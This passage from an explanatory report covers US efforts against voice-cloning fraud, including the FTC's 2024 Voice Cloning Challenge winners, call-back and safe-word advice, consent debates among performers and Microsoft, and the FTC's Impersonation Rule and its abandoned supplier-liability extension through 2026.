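In November 2023 the FTC announced a prize contest for ways to protect people from harmful voice cloning. According to *Comment of the Federal Trade Commission* (2024), a submission to the US telephone regulator, each entry had to do at least one of three things: prevent unauthorised cloning or authenticate a speaker, detect a clone in real time, or check a recording afterwards.

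Entries could earn up to 100 points: 50 for how well the idea worked and how feasible it was to deploy, 30 for how well it would hold up as cloning improved, and 20 for putting the burden on companies instead of consumers. FTC staff chose up to 20 finalists from one-page summaries and optional videos, and three outside experts then read explanations of up to ten pages. Ideas could still be at the concept stage, so a prize did not prove that an idea worked.

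In April 2024 the FTC named four equal winners. Three shared the $35,000 prize pool, receiving about $11,700 each. The fourth, Pindrop Security, which Traynor had co-founded, could not receive money because it had ten or more people.

DeFake, by Ning Zhang of Washington University in St. Louis, is meant to prevent cloning software from producing a convincing copy of a voice. It makes small, calculated changes to a recording before anyone else gets hold of it, and these interfere with the software. In a system like Google's, such changes could push the embedding towards the wrong voice. Zhang called the method "a first step". It cannot protect recordings that are already online, and a fraudster may find cloning software that the changes do not affect.

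OriginStory reverses Costello's idea by marking human speech instead of synthetic speech. Sensors already present in many devices would measure the sound and signals from the speaker's throat and mouth. ASU News' *Don't believe what you hear* (2024) explains that the system would then watermark the speech as human. A fraudster could not avoid suspicion just by using cloning software that adds no watermark, but a missing watermark would be weak evidence of cloning until most phones had the feature. The watermark would also show only that some human was speaking, so a talented mimic would pass the check.

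The other two winners detect clones. AI Detect, from the Maryland company OmniSpeech, uses AI to separate genuine from synthetic voice patterns in consumer and business devices. Pindrop's entry applies liveness detection to calls in real time. Both would face false alarms and need updating as new cloning systems appeared.

The FTC hoped that the winners would reach the market, as some winners of its earlier contests against robocalls had. Pindrop was the closest, since it was already selling detection software at the time of the workshop. Khoury (2024), in *Pindrop Named a Winner in FTC Voice Cloning Challenge*, wrote that the award validated liveness detection as part of a broader approach, but the judges scored a written proposal, so they could not establish how often the product was right. The later progress of the three smaller winners is less clear.

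The FTC concluded that "there is no single solution to this problem". Its technology staff wrote in their account of the contest that one reason is that fraudsters will keep changing their methods to avoid detection, so detectors will have to keep changing too.

### Hanging up and calling back

Traynor also expected that detecting fake voices would take a combination of techniques. *FTC says the tech behind audio deepfakes is getting better* quotes his simpler advice for the meantime: "Hang up and call them back." He made an exception for a state or a very sophisticated hacking group that could reroute the call. The FTC gave the same advice when it announced the contest winners, in a notice that The Sun Times News reposted as *Fighting Back Against Harmful Voice Cloning*. The agency added that people should use a number they already know belongs to the person, since the number on the screen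 may lead back to the fraudster.

Calling the person back on a known number works however good the clone is, because the check doesn't depend on the voice. It would probably have exposed the fake kidnapping of Deborah Del Mastro's daughter. But a caller who claims to be holding a hostage can forbid the victim to hang up. A relative may also fail to answer for an innocent reason, which would seem to confirm the story. Companies can make the check easier by requiring it before any large transfer, so that no employee has to decide alone whether to doubt the boss.

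Families can agree on a safe word that anyone calling for help must give. It lets the person who answers test the caller without hanging up, and cloning software cannot supply a word the fraudster doesn't know. But people have to keep the word secret and remember it under stress, and a relative who really is in trouble might forget it. Del Mastro, who heard only a little crying, would have had to ask the man for the word and refuse to pay when he could not give it.

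## Consent, the law and who is responsible

Calling back and using a safe word both rely on the person who answers the phone to stop the scam. The workshop's speakers also discussed what the law should require of the people who make clones and the companies that sell the software. Before the workshop, WMAR reported that the speakers would address whether someone can clone your voice without permission.

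### Permission to copy a voice

Rebecca Damon, of the performers' union SAG-AFTRA, wanted people to "make an informed decision about how their voices are going to be used". According to VentureBeat, she objected to any use of a performer's voice that conflicts with their beliefs or their other agreements. By that standard, performers would have to consent to each use separately. An actor who records a telephone menu has not agreed to endorse a politician, and may have promised one advertiser not to work for its rivals. Damon also imagined a broadcaster who is about to break a huge story when fake audio of their voice surfaces and ruins their credibility.

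Ashish Jaiman described how Microsoft handled consent without a legal framework. The company listed ways customers might misuse a product, looked for ways to reduce the risk, and could cut off a customer's access if it saw misuse. Customers who wanted to clone a voice had to prove that the speaker had consented and show that their application complied with Microsoft's terms of service. These conditions did not protect people from anyone using another company's software or a free program such as Jemine's.

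Mona Sedky, the federal prosecutor, was confident existing law covered using a clone for fraud. She cited sections 1028 and 1029 of the federal criminal code, which deal with identity fraud and "access devices", such as card numbers and codes that open an account. If a bank recognises its customers by voice, a clone that gets a criminal into an account works much like a stolen card. A grandparent scam doesn't involve breaking into an account, but the general wire fraud law applies to anyone who obtains money by lying over the phone. Sedky thought it was an open question whether acquiring a clone without permission was itself a crime.

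Damon's broadcaster might therefore have to rely on civil law, which offered only patchy protection. IPWatchdog's *AI Voice Cloning* (2023) explains that people don't own their voices under federal copyright law, because the sound of a voice is not "fixed" in the way the statute requires. The broadcaster might sue for "false light", a privacy claim over a misleading portrayal, but some states, including Florida and New York, do not recognise it. Only the person whose voice was cloned may be able to bring such a claim, so it would not help a grandmother who had sent money to a fake grandson.

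Performers continued to press for consent after the workshop. Gizmodo's *Voice Actors Speak Out on AI Regulations They Want to Have* reports that the voice actress Lindsay Rousseau said at a New York Comic Con panel that there were "no legal or legislative protections for our voices". This was an exaggeration because some states let people sue over commercial imitations of their voices, but there was no general federal right. The NO FAKES Act, which would create one, was still a bill when its sponsors reintroduced it in April 2025.

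### Rules for the people who make the calls

FTC staff do not appear to have written a report on the workshop. The FTC's event page lists none, and the agency did not mention one in July 2024 when it described its work on voice cloning to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telephone regulator. It did mention the workshop, its blog posts, its advice to consumers and the Voice Cloning Challenge.

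The FTC's main legal response to impersonation was the Impersonation Rule, which covers far more than AI. The agency began the rulemaking in December 2021, and the rule took effect on 1 April 2024. As Legal Dive explains, it bans posing as a government body or a business, or falsely claiming to act for one, for example with a misleading logo or letterhead. It also covers their officers, so a caller who clones a chief executive's voice to obtain a wire transfer breaks the rule. The rule does not cover a caller who clones a grandson's voice to ask for bail money.

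Both calls were already illegal under section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. The rule makes it easier for the FTC to recover money, which a 2021 Supreme Court decision had made much harder. The agency explained the difference in the Federal Register (2024). Without a rule, it must win a case before its own administrative judge, and any appeal, then file a second case in federal court and prove that the defendant acted fraudulently or dishonestly. With a rule, it can go directly to federal court to seek refunds for victims, and can also ask for civil penalties for a first offence.

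These powers are useful only against someone the FTC can identify and sue. The agency cited research suggesting that the likelihood of getting caught deters people more than the size of the penalty. In 2024 it used the rule against sellers of student debt relief it accused of falsely claiming affiliation with the Department of Education, a deception that doesn't require a cloned voice.

Shortly before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, robocalls using a clone of President Joe Biden's voice urged voters to skip it. The following month, the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, so callers generally need the recipient's prior consent to use them. The Record notes that the announcement came a week before the FTC finalised its rule. The FTC's rule probably would not have applied to the Biden calls, because it covers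 only impersonation in commerce and the calls weren't selling anything.

The FCC's ruling applies to robocallers whether or not they intend to defraud anyone, so it is useful against political calls and unwanted advertising. It is less likely to stop criminals who are already committing wire fraud, since they will probably ignore the consent requirement too. The ruling also does not prevent anyone from cloning a voice.

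In March 2024 the FTC clarified that its existing Telemarketing Sales Rule applies to AI robocalls as well as to calls made by people. Companies that assist telemarketers who break the rule can also be liable, because Congress specifically authorised this. But the rule covers only calls that sell something or ask for a donation, so it doesn't apply to a scammer who fakes a kidnapping and demands a ransom.

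### The proposal to cover relatives and software companies

On 1 March 2024, the FTC published the Impersonation Rule and a proposal to extend it. One change would have banned the impersonation of individuals, bringing the grandparent scam under the rule. The FTC defined an individual as any person or party, "real or fictitious", that was not a business or government, so the ban would also have covered romance fraudsters posing as invented people. This mattered because reported losses to romance scams from 2019 to 2023 were nearly $5 billion, compared with about $339 million for impersonation of family and friends.

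Few of the organisations that commented objected to this change. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the Software & Information Industry Association supported it, though both criticised other parts of the proposal.

They were concerned about the other change, which would have made a company liable for providing goods or services that it knew, or had reason to know, would be used for illegal impersonation. This could have applied to payment processors, call centres and dating sites as well as makers of cloning software. The FTC gave the example of "an AI platform that creates images, video, or text". Supporters of an earlier version argued that such liability would help when a fraudster was abroad, beyond the reach of American courts, but used American companies' services.

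That earlier version, from 2022, did not specify what a company had to know before it became liable. Several trade groups feared that a company could face penalties for a fraud it knew nothing about, so the FTC added the words "know or have reason to know". The table compares this standard with the alternatives that other organisations proposed.

| Proposed by | A supplier would be liable if |
|---|---|
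| FTC, 2022 | It provided the means for the impersonation; the text set no knowledge requirement |
| FTC, 2024 | It knew or had reason to know that its product would be used for illegal impersonation |
| Voice on the Net Coalition, an internet telephony group | It knew about the fraud and took no action to prevent it |
| NCTA, a cable industry group | It actually knew about the fraud and had supplied something deceptive in itself |
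| Consumer Reports | It knew or had reason to know and failed to take reasonable measures |

Brookman and Gedye (2024), in *Comments of Consumer Reports*, made the fullest case for holding suppliers responsible. They argued that consumers cannot reasonably avoid voice-cloning scams, since anyone with a phone may receive a scam call. One member, who had worked in law enforcement and intelligence for more than 60 years, told them he had fallen for a caller who sounded like his nephew.

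Brookman and Gedye based their legal argument on data security. Since 2005 the FTC had held companies responsible for failing to take reasonable precautions against hackers, even though someone else committed the theft. It treated weak security as unfair when it caused significant harm that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that was not outweighed by benefits. Brookman and Gedye wanted the same approach for companies whose products help impostors.

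They also explained why the industry's alternatives would be too weak. If only actual knowledge counted, a company could avoid liability by choosing not to find out what its customers were doing. If the product itself had to be deceptive, the rule would miss money transfer services and other legitimate products that fraudsters use. And if any action against fraud were enough, a company could comply by adding a line to its terms of service telling customers not to break the law.

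Brookman and Gedye acknowledged that the FTC's wording left unclear how much a company had to know to be liable. Every telephone company and every seller of voice clones knows that some of its customers are fraudsters. The whole industry could be liable if this general knowledge is enough, but hardly any company would be if it had to know about a particular customer's plans. The law firm ArentFox Schiff likewise warned in *FTC Seeks Comments on New Impersonation Regulation to Counter Deepfake AI* that it was hard to predict when the FTC would decide that a company had "reason to know" something.

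Consumer Reports' proposed standard largely avoids this problem by focusing on what the company did about a risk everyone knows about. A company would have to adopt each safeguard whose benefits to consumers outweighed its drawbacks, and might have to withhold a product altogether. Some of these decisions would still be hard. *Voice Cloning with Consent* proposes a "voice consent gate", under which software copies a voice only after the speaker agrees aloud. It would stop someone from cloning a stranger's voice from an online video, but it could shut out a patient who has already lost the ability to speak and has only old recordings.

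### Would it have hurt small developers?

Technology groups argued that liability based on what a company should have known would discourage useful products. The Consumer Technology Association and TechNet, a network of technology executives, asked whether companies would have to police their customers and what that would cost. TechFreedom, a think tank, asked whether the provision could apply to AI tools covered by Section 230, the law that shields online services from liability for much of what their users post.

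The burden would probably have fallen hardest on small developers. A large company can hire people to check consent forms and investigate complaints, while a start-up may have to spend much of its budget on the same work. Someone who publishes cloning software for free has no customer accounts to suspend. It is unclear whether a student like Jemine would have had "reason to know" that strangers would use the program for fraud, or what the student could have done about it afterwards.

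The FTC said the proposal would create no compliance costs, because knowingly supplying the means for a deception was already illegal. Andreessen Horowitz disputed this, and Consumer Reports' own argument suggests that the firm was right. Consumer Reports expected the rule to prompt companies to add safeguards, and accepted that some would have to pay for them. It considered this a reasonable cost of doing business and said that many of the affected companies were large. Its examples, however, included OpenAI and Microsoft, which had developed cloning tools but held them back from general release. These examples are weak evidence about the finances of the smaller companies already selling clones.

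Critics also challenged the legal basis. The FTC Act does not expressly allow the agency to penalise people for assisting a fraud, as the telemarketing law does, so the FTC relied on court decisions about people who give someone else the means to deceive. The Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, argued that these decisions require the supplier to pass on a false statement, and that the FTC had identified no case of this. The objection has some force for voice cloning, where the customer usually writes the lie and the company supplies only the voice. But the FTC could point to an older, broader principle that anyone who gives another person "a means of consummating a fraud" also breaks the law.

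Given these disputes, a reasonableness standard seems better than the FTC's wording. It could account for a developer's size and control over its software, and would make it clearer to companies how to comply. But it would still need a firmer legal basis, which Congress could provide.

### The proposal stalls

In December 2024 the FTC announced in the Federal Register (2024) that it would not proceed with liability for suppliers "at this time", citing only "further consideration". Every factual dispute that commenters had asked the FTC to resolve concerned this provision, so dropping it also removed the need for cross-examination at the public hearing. According to the FTC, the commissioners approved the notice 5-0.

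The hearing took place on 17 January 2025, three days before the change of administration, and dealt only with the ban on impersonating individuals. EPIC's *Consumer Advocates Written Testimony* (2025) supported the rule on behalf of consumer groups. The advocacy group Truth in Advertising also took part, and its timeline, *FTC Impersonation Scams Rule Comments*, ends with the hearing.

Consumer Reports investigated six voice-cloning apps in 2025, without such a rule in place, and found that most of them, which were free or cheap to use online, had no meaningful safeguards against fraud or misuse. Six products are a small sample, and the test could not show how often criminals used them. But it showed that the proof of consent Jaiman had described at the workshop was far from standard practice five years later.

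In August 2025 the organisation delivered a petition with more than 75,000 signatures to the FTC. Consumer Reports' *More than 75,000 consumers urge FTC to crack down* sets out its demands that the agency use its existing section 5 powers to investigate companies whose products facilitate voice-cloning scams, and that it resume work on the ban on impersonating individuals. The organisation also asked state attorneys general to investigate the companies under state laws, which they could do without the FTC.

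The FTC has since moved further from holding AI companies responsible for what their customers do. In 2024 it obtained an order against Rytr, an AI writing assistant. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider, the order barred the company from offering services that allegedly helped users write false product reviews. The case involved text, but it rested on much the same idea as the abandoned provision, that a company can be liable for supplying a tool for deception. The FTC set the order aside in December 2025, which makes a similar case against a voice-cloning company less likely.

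New rules on AI also seem unlikely. In January 2026 Chris Mufarrige, the head of the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection, said there was "no appetite for anything AI-related" in its rulemaking plans, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *FTC to Avoid AI Regs, Focus on Kids’ Privacy, Sparing Rulemaking* (2026). That April the agency told the Senate that its focus was vigorous enforcement of the law (*Testimony of the Federal Trade Commission*, 2026).

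A ban on impersonating individuals could still go ahead, because it would apply to any impostor and need not mention AI. The FTC's *Regulatory Agenda* for 2026 lists the Impersonation Rule among its current rulemakings but doesn't say what the agency plans to do with it. Most entries are part of the FTC's ten-year reviews of its rules, but a review would be early for a rule that took effect in 2024. The entry may refer to the unfinished extension to individuals, but the FTC drew up the agenda under an executive order on deregulation, so it could equally mean that the agency intends to trim the rule.
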